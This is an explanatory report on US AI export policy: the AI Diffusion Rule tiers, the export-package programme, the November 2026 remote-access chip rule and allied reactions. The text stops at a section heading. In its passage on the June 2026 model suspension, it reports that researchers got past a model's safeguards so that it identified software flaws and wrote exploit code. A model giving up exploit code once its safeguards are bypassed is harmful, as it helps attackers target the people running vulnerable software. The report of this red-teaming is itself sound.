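# Does the US pursuit of AI dominance alienate allies and push other countries toward Chinese AI?

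## What the United States has done: country tiers, export packages and new chip licences

Advanced AI depends on a fairly small set of products, including chips, the cloud services that rent them out, and AI models. American companies design or sell many of the best ones. Since January 2025 the US government has tried to control which countries may buy these products, and how many. Since July 2025 it has also tried to get as many countries as possible to buy them. It calls the goal "dominance", meaning US leadership in AI technology and its use around the world. Officials use "the American AI stack" to mean the full set of products: chips, data centres, cloud services, models and applications.

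Whether this wins countries over or puts them off is in dispute. Critics expect allies to seek AI sovereignty, the ability to use and govern AI without a foreign government or company being able to cut it off. They expect other countries to hedge by keeping ties with both Washington and Beijing so that they depend on neither. China offers such countries an alternative source of chips and models. Huawei's Ascend chips are the main Chinese alternative to chips from the American firm Nvidia, and Chinese companies publish strong open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. China also leads the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), a diplomatic body founded in Shanghai in July 2026.

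Washington's measures are easy to misunderstand, partly because officials never enforced the best-known one and the newest is only weeks old.

### Why a chip needs a licence

An export licence is a government's permission to send a particular item to a particular buyer or country. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, decides on licences for goods with both civilian and military uses. The outcome depends largely on the standard its officials apply. They normally grant a licence under a "presumption of approval" and refuse it under a "presumption of denial". Under "case-by-case review", they may do either.

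Advanced AI chips came under these controls in October 2022. The chips provide compute, the computing power for training and running AI models, which weapons laboratories and hospitals can both use. The Bureau of Industry and Security says in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that the purpose is to restrict China's ability to obtain technology for modernising its military.

Factories in Taiwan make most of these chips, but the Bureau claims authority over the chips through the "foreign direct product rule", which brings a chip made abroad under US law if its makers relied on certain American technology or software. The licence requirement also depends on where the buyer is headquartered. Quartz (2026) reported that in May 2026 the Bureau reminded exporters that sales to a Chinese company's subsidiary in a third country have required a licence since 2023, just as sales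 to its parent do. The requirement covers chips that Chinese companies buy, but the Bureau did not address those they rent by the hour in other companies' data centres until November 2026.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

In its last days in office, the Biden administration extended the licence requirement for advanced chips to the entire world, with a set of exceptions. It did so through the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, which was published in the Federal Register on 15 January 2025 (90 FR 4544). The White House fact sheet *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) described the aim as ensuring that the world's AI "runs on American rails" while denying adversaries access to them.

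How much a buyer could get depended on where it was and where it had its headquarters. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, a law firm's guide, sorts the world into the tiers by which the rule became known:

- **Tier 1** was the United States and 18 partners. Ten were members of the European Union (Germany, France, Italy, Spain, the Netherlands, Belgium, Ireland, Denmark, Sweden and Finland). The other eight were the United Kingdom, Norway, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand. Companies located and headquartered there could buy chips without a licence and without a cap, once they had certified that they would not pass them on.
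- **Tier 2** was every country not in the other two groups. Switzerland, Israel and India were in it. So were 17 of the European Union's 27 members, Poland and Portugal among them, because only ten had made the first list.
- **Tier 3** was Macau and 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. Applications to send chips there faced a presumption of denial, as before.

The novelty was the national cap on Tier 2. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an archived copy of the regulation, gives it as 790,000,000 units of "total processing performance" (TPP) per country for 2025 to 2027. To get a chip's TPP, take the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, and multiply by the length of each operation in bits. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip when officials were drafting the rule, manages about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and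 989 × 16 is roughly 15,800. So:

790,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = 50,000 chips

The White House used the same round figure. Because the cap measured computing power rather than the number of chips, a country that bought newer, faster chips would have reached it with fewer of them. The cap applied to the total over all three years, excluding chips that had arrived before 2025. The policy was to presume approval for applications up to the cap and deny those beyond it. A government could double its allowance, to about 100,000 chips, by signing an arrangement that aligned its export controls, clean energy and technology security with Washington's.

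Any buyer outside Tier 3 could have received up to 26,900,000 TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a licence, and these small orders would not have counted towards the national cap. The White House expected the overwhelming majority of orders to qualify, especially those from universities and hospitals.

Operators of large data centres could seek advance approval through a separate route. A company with its headquarters in Tier 1 could become a "universal" validated end user, which let it build in any country outside Tier 3 on a single authorisation. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework* (2025), such a company had to keep at least 75% of its advanced chips in Tier 1 and could place no more than 7% in any one country outside Tier 1. An American company also had to keep at least half of its advanced chips in the United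 States.

A company from Tier 2 could apply to be a "national" validated end user, separately for each country. Its allowance rose from 633,000,000 TPP (some 40,000 H100s) in early 2025 to 5,064,000,000 (some 320,000) in 2027. The Bureau of Industry and Security confirmed in *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) that approved operators' chips did not count against the host country's cap. A single approved company could therefore have acquired more than six times as many chips as all the unapproved buyers in the same country combined, excluding small orders. Descriptions of the rule as a flat limit of 50,000 chips per country omit this separate allowance.

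To be approved, an operator had to have US government-grade cybersecurity, windowless server halls, and either round-the-clock guards or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response, according to AGORA's copy of the regulation. A Tier 2 company also needed an arrangement between its government and Washington. Operators could not train the most powerful models outside Tier 1 without permission. They also had to show that they no longer depended on advanced chips or networking equipment from Chinese companies, so an approved data centre could not run Nvidia and Ascend chips side by side.

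The last part of the rule dealt with model weights, the numerical parameters that a model learns in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. The Bureau required a licence to send abroad the weights of models trained with 10^26 or more computing operations. Companies with headquarters outside Tier 1 faced a presumption of denial. Open-weight models were exempt, as were closed models less capable than the best open one. Using a model over the internet still required no licence. A bank in Warsaw could have kept using an American model, and an American company could have run that model from a secure data centre in Poland, but a Polish company could not ordinarily have held the weights itself.

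### Rescission, and the word "dominance"

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. On 13 May the Commerce Department, by then under President Trump, announced that it would rescind the rule and told its enforcement officers not to enforce it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). The Department argued that the rule would have burdened American companies and damaged diplomatic relations with dozens of countries by downgrading them to "second-tier status". It promised a replacement but gave no date, and the old text remained in the regulations for another eighteen months.

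In July 2025 the White House published America's AI Action Plan, which made "dominance" official policy. Its introduction opens with the claim that the United States "is in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence". In a statement at the front, Trump calls it a national security imperative to achieve and maintain "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance".

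The plan's chapter on allies proposes to export the full stack to every country willing to join "America's AI alliance", and warns that if the United States does not meet foreign demand, those countries will "turn to our rivals". It also calls on allies to copy US export controls and not to "backfill" by selling China what American companies are barred from selling. It recommends using the foreign direct product rule and secondary tariffs against allies that do.

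In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) eased part of US policy towards China itself by moving certain chip exports to China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review.

### Selling the stack

Trump acted on the plan's export proposal at once, signing Executive Order 14320, "Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack", on 23 July 2025. The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to set up a programme, and the Department launched the American AI Exports Program on the deadline, 21 October. The programme aims to extend American leadership and reduce other countries' dependence on AI from US adversaries, according to the law firm Baker Botts' *U.S. Launches American AI Exports Program*.

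Under the export programme, companies form a consortium, which an American member must lead, and offer a package covering hardware, data pipelines and labelling, models, security and applications. The Department picks the packages it wants to promote. By July 2026 it had received 78 applications, three times its estimate, according to the news agency IANS (2026) in *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race*. Officials quoted in the article worried about having too few staff to handle the applications.

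On 16 November 2026 the Department named the first 33 packages. Stan (2026) reports in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* that American commercial diplomats will now offer them to foreign governments and customers from a "menu". The support consists of priority in government-to-government talks, faster review of export licences and referral for federal financing, none of which guarantees a licence, a loan or a sale. Salesforce's package, for example, combines its own cloud architecture on US infrastructure, data management from Informatica, and AI agents that run on Salesforce's or other companies' models. A second phase, which opened for applications on 30 November, lets a company seek support for a single deal without assembling the whole stack.

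The "SI" in that title stands for "super intelligence". In autumn 2026, under Executive Order 14434, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence", US agencies began replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The exports programme is now officially the American SI Exports Program. The International Trade Administration's *National SI Center* (2026), a web page for the office meant to be the main gateway for such exports, still has a picture labelled "National AI Center". In these documents the new term covers the same chips and software as before, and does not mean a machine that outthinks people.

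Washington also makes large deals with individual governments. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026), from November, describes a deal that opens the way for exports of advanced chips worth tens of billions of dollars.

Pax Silica, launched in late 2025, is a non-binding US-led coalition on AI supply chains. The State Department followed it in August 2026 with a programme to speed up trade with allies in AI-related materials, according to PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026).

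### The chip rule of November 2026

The Commerce Department issued new restrictions in the same week that it named the 33 packages. The restrictions, set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), have been in force since 19 November. Unusually, the bureau's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with drafting the rule.

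Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. The Bureau of Industry and Security cites a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion", meaning that chips sold there may end up with Chinese users. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries. Companies with an American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter reports the shipment. An American cloud company can therefore equip its own data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian company's supplier has to apply for one. Governments that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions, further licence requirements or a lower status in the US export control system.

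The other main restriction covers rented compute in data centres anywhere in the world. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre that supplies "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at 12,000,000 TPP, added up across linked sites. By the arithmetic above, that is about 760 H100s, a small fraction of what a leading laboratory uses. An operator that takes on such customers later also needs a licence, and operators that already had such customers have 90 days to get one. Officials will review applications case by case. Recommendation systems like those used by online shops and social media companies are exempt. American-owned operators are not, because the exemption for American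 ownership covers only the licences for the five countries.

The rule also makes it harder for some foreign chip designers to show that the controls don't cover the chips they order from a factory.

The Bureau formally removed the AI Diffusion Rule, including the worldwide licence requirement, the national caps and the control on model weights. Morrison Foerster notes that the Bureau kept an exception for companies in the chip supply chain and the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule. Licence requirements again apply to older groups of countries, which include Gulf states such as Qatar. Poland and Switzerland, once in Tier 2, are in none of these groups and now have neither a cap nor a licence requirement based on destination. Malaysia and Brazil were also in Tier 2, but the licence requirement has returned for them under another rule.

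## The main positions and the strongest case for each

Washington's export packages and its chip licences come from rival ideas about how the United States can stay ahead in AI. Supporters of both assume that it should, but many people abroad and some AI researchers disagree.

### Exports win partners

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was President Trump's AI adviser in 2025, argues that countries compete in AI much as software companies do. A product becomes the standard when other people build on it, so a country that wants to lead in AI should spread its chips and models as widely as it can. "Diffusion, again, is how technology companies win," he told an industry audience in June 2025, according to MeriTalk's *Sacks Lays Out How US Can Win AI Race, Warns of Repercussions*. He said the US would have lost if Huawei was "everywhere" in five years, with 80% of the market, CIO Dive reported.

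The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, argues in *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China* that early sales matter so much because of network effects. Once hardware, software and trained people gather around one country's products, each new user gives the next a reason to choose the same ones. China could benefit too, and the institute gives the example of Transsion, Africa's largest smartphone company, which has made Chinese models the default on its phones.

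Sacks also made a diplomatic argument. *Trump's AI Gamble*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, reports that the AI Diffusion Rule put some 150 countries in Tier 2 and that many of their governments were furious, particularly in the Gulf. In July 2025 Sacks noted that the United States already had hostile relations with Iran, on one side of the Persian Gulf, and asked the question that Combs (2025) took as its title, *'Do we have to alienate everybody?'* He agreed with the critics that American AI policy can drive friends away, but he blamed the rationing. He supported the goal of dominance and wanted American technology "to dominate the globe", as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump's top tech expert warns US can't get complacent in AI competition*.

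Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, told governments in Delhi in February 2026 that no country can build the whole AI stack alone, and that those that try will fall behind while they wait (*Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, 2026). He said they should buy the best components now and let their own companies develop alongside, an approach he called "real AI sovereignty". "They build it; it's yours," he said of American data centres. He backed this with a scheme to fit partner countries' companies into the American stack, new lending programmes, and a branch of the Peace Corps for technical volunteers.

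*The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez, 2026) objects that Washington is offering sovereignty on its own terms while many countries are trying to depend less on the United States. A government can own a data centre and still need American permission for the next shipment of chips. US officials also made Kratsios's promise of "strategic autonomy" harder to believe when, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Pax Silica*, they drafted a letter in August 2026 warning 35 countries in Pax Silica and a related AI partnership that they could not also join China's framework.

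Jacob Helberg, the State Department official who designed Pax Silica, makes the economic case against each country building its own AI. In *The Digital Sovereignty Trap* (2026), he imagines forty governments each paying for a national cloud and a national model. They duplicate one another's work in markets too small to support even one such project, and by the time they finish, the leading technology has advanced. He points out that the United States had no domestic company to build the core of its 5G networks, so it bought the equipment from allies and focused on the software that runs on top.

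The 5G precedent is less reassuring from the buyer's side, because the main allied suppliers were Ericsson and Nokia, and neither Sweden nor Finland could realistically have used base stations to put pressure on Washington. Anton Leicht's *Forging a Pax Silica* answers the worry about dependence better. He imagines alliances in which each side holds something the other needs. The Netherlands, for example, could use its chipmaking machines as leverage to offset America's leverage over AI models. He accepts that allies would get less unconditional assurance than before.

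OpenAI makes a similar argument. When it launched OpenAI for Countries in May 2025, it offered to help governments build data centres, adapt ChatGPT to their languages and public services, and set up national funds for start-ups (OpenAI, 2025). In return, partner countries would invest in Stargate, the company's data-centre project, and "thus in continued US-led AI leadership". OpenAI's initial goal was ten projects. The company says the programme spreads "democratic AI", meaning that people are free to choose how they use AI, governments do not use it to amass control, and companies compete in a free market.

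That definition doesn't require an American supplier, but OpenAI's guiding principles for the initiative included a coalition for "U.S.-built democratic AI" and keeping the most advanced infrastructure in America. The first partner it announced was the United Arab Emirates, which is not a democracy. OpenAI also has a commercial motive. Axios' *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI* (2025) describes global expansion as one key to making the company's huge investments pay off.

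The main objection to the government's export programme is that it may change very little. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, warn that it could approve deals that companies would have made anyway. *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026), from the Berlin think tank GPPi, adds that officials could claim such deals as political victories. Winter-Levy and Tawil also see two dilemmas: the deals that need government help are the most likely to fail commercially, and the countries where China is a credible rival are the most inclined to hedge. They argue that the Commerce Department has left the choice of deals and countries to whichever companies apply.

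In *Making American AI Export Promotion Work*, Leicht replies that promotion can bring forward good deals that are stuck because a government lacks staff or doesn't know what is on offer. Left to themselves, companies serve the places that are profitable. This is plausible, but it needs evidence that a particular deal was stuck. The agreement OpenAI signed with Chile in November 2026, with the export programme's support, can't settle the matter, because it is non-binding and commits nobody to any investment (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI for Chile aims to train civil servants and back startups*). Winter-Levy and Tawil would keep the programme but have officials choose the countries that matter and favour uses of AI that a customer would find hard to switch away from.

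### Controls hand markets to China

The companies that sell and rent out chips attacked the tiers from the start. In a January 2025 blog post, *Export Control Diffusion Confusion*, Oracle executive Ken Glueck wrote that the rule would shrink the market for American chip and cloud companies and probably push much of the world towards Chinese technology. Ned Finkle of Nvidia called the rule "misguided" the same month and said it would do nothing for American security.

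Microsoft took a narrower position. In February 2025, its president, Brad Smith, asked the new administration to drop the caps on Tier 2 countries but keep the security standards. He was concerned about customers' confidence, since a Swiss or Polish customer who fears that American computing power will run out has a reason to look for another supplier before it does. In its testimony to Congress, *Winning the AI race*, Microsoft argued that no country can win alone.

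Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argues that buyers who can't get American chips will turn to Huawei rather than give up on AI. In June 2025 he put Huawei's technology a generation behind Nvidia's. If the United States stays out of China, he warned, Huawei has that market covered and "has got everybody else covered" too, according to Tom's Hardware's *White House crypto and AI adviser warns China catching up*. Each sale helps pay for Huawei's next chip and gives programmers a reason to learn its software. In time, even buyers who are free to choose Nvidia may prefer Huawei's Ascend chips.

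Some officials apply this reasoning to China itself. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, argued that selling China older American chips takes revenue from Huawei and slows it down, according to Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025). Helberg has also defended selling China some Nvidia chips, Kyiv Post's *State Dept. Defends China Chip Exports, Unveils Pax Silica Supply-Chain Initiative* reported. In June 2025, by contrast, Sacks wanted to keep the leading chips out of China and sell freely almost everywhere else.

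All three companies stood to gain from looser rules, because Nvidia sells the chips and Oracle and Microsoft rent them out. Their forecasts of what foreign buyers would do may still have been right, but nobody could check them because the rule never took effect.

The argument also depends on Huawei having chips to spare. If it can't make enough for Chinese customers, a Brazilian buyer whom Washington turns away may get none. American sales in China may not hold Huawei back for long either, because Beijing told the country's large technology companies to stop buying Nvidia chips around the time Krishnan was making his case.

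Models are different because factory capacity doesn't limit how many people can download them. In June 2026 the White House asked OpenAI to delay the wide release of a new model, after it had already forced Anthropic to suspend access to two of its own. Sacks, who had left government by then, complained that this departed from Trump's strategy of winning through innovation. "We deviate from that strategy at our peril," he wrote in a post quoted in Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). Such restrictions could slow American developers but not their Chinese rivals, many of which publish their models' weights.

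### The danger is selling too freely

Biden's officials disagreed with the companies and thought that exporting chips without limits was the greater risk. Their rule aimed to stop smuggling to China, keep AI development from moving to the Gulf and limit Chinese companies' use of rented chips, according to TBPN Digest's *National security advisor Divyansh Kaushik on AI diffusion to the Gulf* (2025). Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, compared frontier AI with batteries and chipmaking, industries that America had let go abroad and was paying heavily to bring back. The Gulf states have cheap energy and plenty of money, so without limits companies might train the most capable models there, where Washington would have less control over who used the machines or copied the weights.

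The caps were also a bargaining tool, since buyers in Tier 2 could get more chips by accepting American security terms. A buyer has a reason to accept such terms only while it has no better supplier. Supporters of controls therefore want to use the advantage while it lasts, whereas Huang thinks that using it creates the rival supplier. Much of this disagreement is about how soon Huawei could supply the rest of the world.

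Unlike much of the industry, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, supported the rule. In *Securing America's Compute Advantage*, published in April 2025, it asked for more enforcement funding and for Tier 2 countries with secure data centres to get more chips through agreements with Washington. It also wanted to reduce the number of chips a buyer could order without a licence, since a smuggler could split a large purchase into many small ones. Anthropic had its own interest in the rule, because it competes with Chinese developers and needs the same chips that foreign buyers want.

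Anthropic described smugglers hiding chips in a fake pregnancy bump and among live lobsters. Nvidia dismissed these as "tall tales". A few months later, Sacks argued that AI chips are nothing like diamonds in a briefcase, because they sit in large, heavy servers and an inspector can visit a data centre to check that they are still there. That is a reasonable answer on smuggling, but inspections wouldn't detect renting, because a Chinese company can use chips in Malaysia without moving them. The administration that Sacks had served covered this kind of use in its licence rule of November 2026.

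This camp and the exporters clash most directly over the Gulf. In May 2025 Sacks told an audience in Riyadh that diffusion was "not a risk with a friend like Saudi Arabia at all", according to Economy Middle East's *U.S. seeks stronger tech ties with Saudi Arabia, Middle East partners*. ChinaTalk's *About That AI Middle East Deal* says the Gulf deals might be good if the security arrangements hold, but that Sacks's public case for them made them look worse. The National Security Council replied that leading in AI and keeping the technology from adversaries are "not mutually exclusive", according to Axios' *Trump's AI deals in Gulf stir China fears back home* (2025).

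Others would accept the deals and ask for more in return. Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* suggests making Gulf governments replace Chinese cloud services with American ones. There is some evidence that such pressure works. The head of Humain, a Saudi AI company, promised never to buy from Huawei, according to Bloomberg Government's *Saudi AI Chief Vows to Avoid Huawei Tech* (2025). Exporters can cite this as a partner won, but Humain made the promise while it still needed Washington's approval for American chips, which is how defenders of controls say leverage should work.

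Anthropic's record on the Gulf is mixed. In a July 2025 memo reported by *Wired*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told staff that the company would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar, even though this would probably enrich authoritarian rulers. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he listed undemocratic countries with large data centres among the possible sources of danger, because their governments could seize the centres.

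In Congress, China hawks have tried to write tighter controls into law. Senator Tom Cotton's Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require exporters to equip advanced chips with location verification. Senator Jim Banks's GAIN AI Act would give American buyers the first chance to buy chips that companies want to sell to China. The Senate included the GAIN AI Act in its version of the annual defence bill in autumn 2025, but negotiators left it out of the final text that December.

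In January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved Representative Brian Mast's AI OVERWATCH Act, which would let Congress block chip sales to China much as it can block arms sales. The same month, the full House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to rented compute. The Commerce Department's November rule does part of this by regulation.

### Seeking dominance is itself the mistake

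European advocates of digital sovereignty want to reduce dependence on foreign suppliers. *EuroStack* (2025), by Francesca Bria and her co-authors, calls for Europe to build up its own chips, clouds and AI because it relies on foreign companies for most of its digital technology. A supplier that controls a service can switch it off, so customers have to plan for that even if the supplier is friendly today.

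In June 2026 Washington gave sovereignty advocates their best example. The Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two newest models on unspecified national security grounds, and access returned about three weeks later. Helberg published his essay against digital sovereignty during those weeks. In a later interview with Nayan Seth (2026), *Anthropic, China and why Pax Silica architect thinks the US can keep*, he defended the ban as a way to protect critical infrastructure, including that of allies, from cyberattacks. He may well have been right about the risk. But sovereignty advocates object that Washington alone made the decision, and it can still cut off access even if it had a good reason this time.

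Helberg's warning about forty identical national projects is a serious reply, since most countries could not afford a full stack of their own. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) partly accepts it, arguing that no middle power can match the United States or China alone, but that together they could keep a real choice. That depends on governments agreeing on whose companies get the work. *An "America First" Tech Stack Cannot Be America Alone*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes another compromise, in which the United States exports its partners' technology along with its own.

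At the Shanghai conference in July 2026, Xi Jinping argued that no country should monopolise AI and called its development "a symphony of international cooperation", according to *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (Stanciuc, 2026). A Chinese paper for the United Nations that month argued that every country has the right to choose its own path in digital technology. *As US ups stakes on AI, can China win over the world* (Lim and Wen, 2026) reported that Xi also warned of "new historical injustices" from unequal access.

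This argument has some merit for poorer countries. They had no say in which tier they were placed in, and once they have downloaded a Chinese open-weight model, nobody can take it back. But China also seeks the kind of influence it criticizes. A government that runs its services on a Chinese cloud can also be cut off from abroad, and in 2025 Beijing used its near-monopoly on rare earths by restricting exports.

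AI safety researchers have a different worry, which doesn't depend on how allies react. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that talk of a race is dangerous whether or not a race exists. If officials believe that a rival will use any pause to win, they will see slowing down to test a system or talking to the rival about shared risks as surrender. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh questioned the evidence that China was racing for the same goal.

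The exchange in Washington in September 2026 went much as the researchers feared. Amodei called for slower development, with support from Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI. Trump dismissed warnings of extinction as a "hoax" and suggested that a slowdown would help China. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he said, as Lim and Wen reported. His defenders can answer that the rivalry is real whatever anyone calls it, and that a country that slows down alone may lose its lead. But the researchers want the United States and China to agree on limits together, as Washington and Moscow did on nuclear missiles in 1972 while still rivals.

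Some of these disputes are about values, and no evidence will settle them. Two are about facts: whether allies have turned away from the United States, and whether countries that adopt Chinese AI do so because of American policy. The answers may differ. An ally can resent the United States and still buy more American chips every year, and a company in Nairobi may choose a Chinese model because it is free to download, without knowing about US limits on chip exports.

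## Have allies turned away from the United States?

An ally "alienated" by American AI policy may resent what Washington has done, be paying for its own data centres and models so that it needs the United States less, or be switching to Chinese suppliers. Evidence for one of these is weak evidence for the others.

### Reactions to the tiers

Resentment is easiest to isolate in allies' response to the AI Diffusion Rule, because the rule never took effect and no ally lost access to chips under it. In January 2025, governments were reacting to the tier the rule assigned them and to the prospect of a future cap on their chip imports.

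The European Commission objected on the day of the announcement. In a *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič*, its technology and trade chiefs wrote that the EU should be able to buy American chips without limits, and that it was "an economic opportunity for the US, not a security risk". Members of the European Parliament also complained that Washington had divided the single market by splitting EU countries between two tiers, according to the European Parliament's *US export controls of AI chips* (2025).

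Notes from Poland (2025) reported that Dariusz Standerski, a Polish deputy digital affairs minister, said his country was using less than 10% of its new limit but faced a long-term problem. On 16 January Polish officials met a State Department envoy and asked for a change in Poland's favour, according to a government reply to the Sejm, the lower house of parliament. The Americans hinted at a review but gave no details.

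When the Commerce Department announced in May that it would scrap the rule, the Polish embassy in Washington publicly thanked the Trump administration. Foreign Minister Radosław Sikorski called the affair a storm in a teacup, according to PAP's *US to scrap restrictions on advanced chips exports to Poland*. He said the quota had been five times what Poland needed, "but we were annoyed there were some categories and groups". Poland objected mostly to its status in the ranking, and the objection faded once the ranking was dropped.

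Switzerland's economy minister, Guy Parmelin, complained that the classification wasn't transparent, the retailer's magazine Digitec reported. His officials then hired Akin Gump, one of Washington's biggest lobbying firms, to help the country get full access to the chips, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland hires US lobby firm to secure access to AI chips*.

Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, brought up the US limits on AI chips with the US commerce secretary in February 2025. The head of the Defence Ministry's AI branch told parliament that the limits would move Israel away from "defense independence". Globes' *Trump administration reaffirms AI chip restrictions on Israel* reported that, for the time being, the ministry was speeding up its purchases of American chips before the rule took effect.

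India had a more practical objection, because it expected to reach its cap. In April 2025, at a meeting of Indian and American officials, companies and researchers held by the think tank Carnegie India, an executive from an American chip company said that India would soon pass 50,000 chips, and that the cap would be nearer 17,000 for newer, faster ones. According to *The India-U.S. TRUST Initiative* (Chaudhuri and Mohanty, 2025), the participants generally accepted the reasons for controls but wanted caps to take account of a country's population, AI use and friendliness to the United States. They also wanted Washington to promote American open-weight models, so that Indian developers would not have to build on "untrusted but accessible" ones.

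All of this was lobbying for more American technology. Some Polish industry experts did warn that the limits might push countries towards Chinese suppliers, according to Polskie Radio's *Polish AI ambitions threatened by U.S. chip export limits* (2025), but that was only a forecast. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* argued that Tier 2 countries might instead gradually build a modest AI stack of their own, good enough to give them some independence. This shift would show up in budgets and procurement long before it showed up in diplomacy, and it could continue even after the limits were lifted.

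### Paris and the United Nations

Allies have also quarrelled with Washington over who should write the rules for AI. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told European leaders that excessive regulation could kill the industry and that the United States would not accept foreign governments "tightening the screws" on its technology companies. He said America wanted to be their partner of choice, and warned them against working with authoritarian governments.

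About 60 countries, including France, Germany, Japan, India and China, signed the summit's declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI. The United States and Britain refused. Britain said it refused because the text offered too little practical clarity on global governance and didn't deal properly with national security, which is nearly the opposite of Vance's complaint about too much regulation. Poland's digital affairs minister used the Paris summit to ask Vance to lift the chip limits, Froggyweb reported.

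The split at the United Nations was wider. In August 2025 the General Assembly agreed without a vote to set up an international scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue between governments. A month later Kratsios told the Security Council that the United States totally rejected centralised control and global governance of AI by international bodies. The Assembly voted 117 to 2 in February 2026 to appoint the panel's 40 members. Only Paraguay joined the United States in voting against, while Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did China and Russia.

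The vote was lopsided, but the allies risked very little by supporting the panel. It assesses evidence and can't bind anyone, and governments don't give up chips or contracts by voting for it. The vote is good evidence that allies reject Washington's view of international rules, but it has almost no bearing on whose technology they will buy, even though they voted on the same side as China.

### The suspension of June 2026

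The events of June 2026 give critics of American policy a much stronger case. That month, the US government took away something people in allied countries were already using.

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 only for a small group of trusted organisations to use in defending computer systems. Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. On 12 June, the company received an order to suspend access to both models for any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed the Commerce Department sent the order.

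The company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its older models kept working.

The letter contained no details of the security concern. Anthropic later said in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic tested other models and found that several weaker ones, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. The company had an interest in playing down the danger, but if its tests were right, the order kept foreigners from using an American model while they could still find the same flaws with a Chinese one.

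The order also treated allies and rivals alike. In June, a German engineer was in the same position as a Russian one, whereas the AI Diffusion Rule had at least put Germany and Japan in a better group than Russia.

Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier responded on 14 June that such measures "should not be discriminatory against partners", according to Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026). The next day Virkkunen called Europe an economic opportunity and not a security risk, News.at's *EU-Kommission kritisiert US-Sperre für KI-Modelle* (2026) reported. She had used almost the same words about the chip tiers seventeen months earlier. This time she added that the episode "underlines the need for Europe's technological sovereignty" and called for Europe to quickly adopt measures to reduce dependence on foreign technology, according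 to Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut* (2026).

Austria's state secretary for digitalisation, Alexander Pröll, went further. He wrote to Virkkunen proposing that the EU explore "the strategic establishment and participation of Anthropic within the European Union", and offered the company legal certainty, market access and capital. The Next Web's *Austria asks the EU to consider giving Anthropic a home in Europe* (2026) notes that he didn't say whether he meant a subsidiary, a shareholding or something looser. Any of these might not have worked, because an American company with an office in Vienna would still have to obey an American export order. But the letter shows that Austria wanted the same American model with a better guarantee of access.

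Washington let some American organisations back into Mythos 5 on 26 June, before any foreign ones. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access to both models the next day. Under the terms reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for future models and report malicious activity. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the restrictions. By then, some European lawmakers were calling this power a "kill switch".

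### What Europe has paid for and signed
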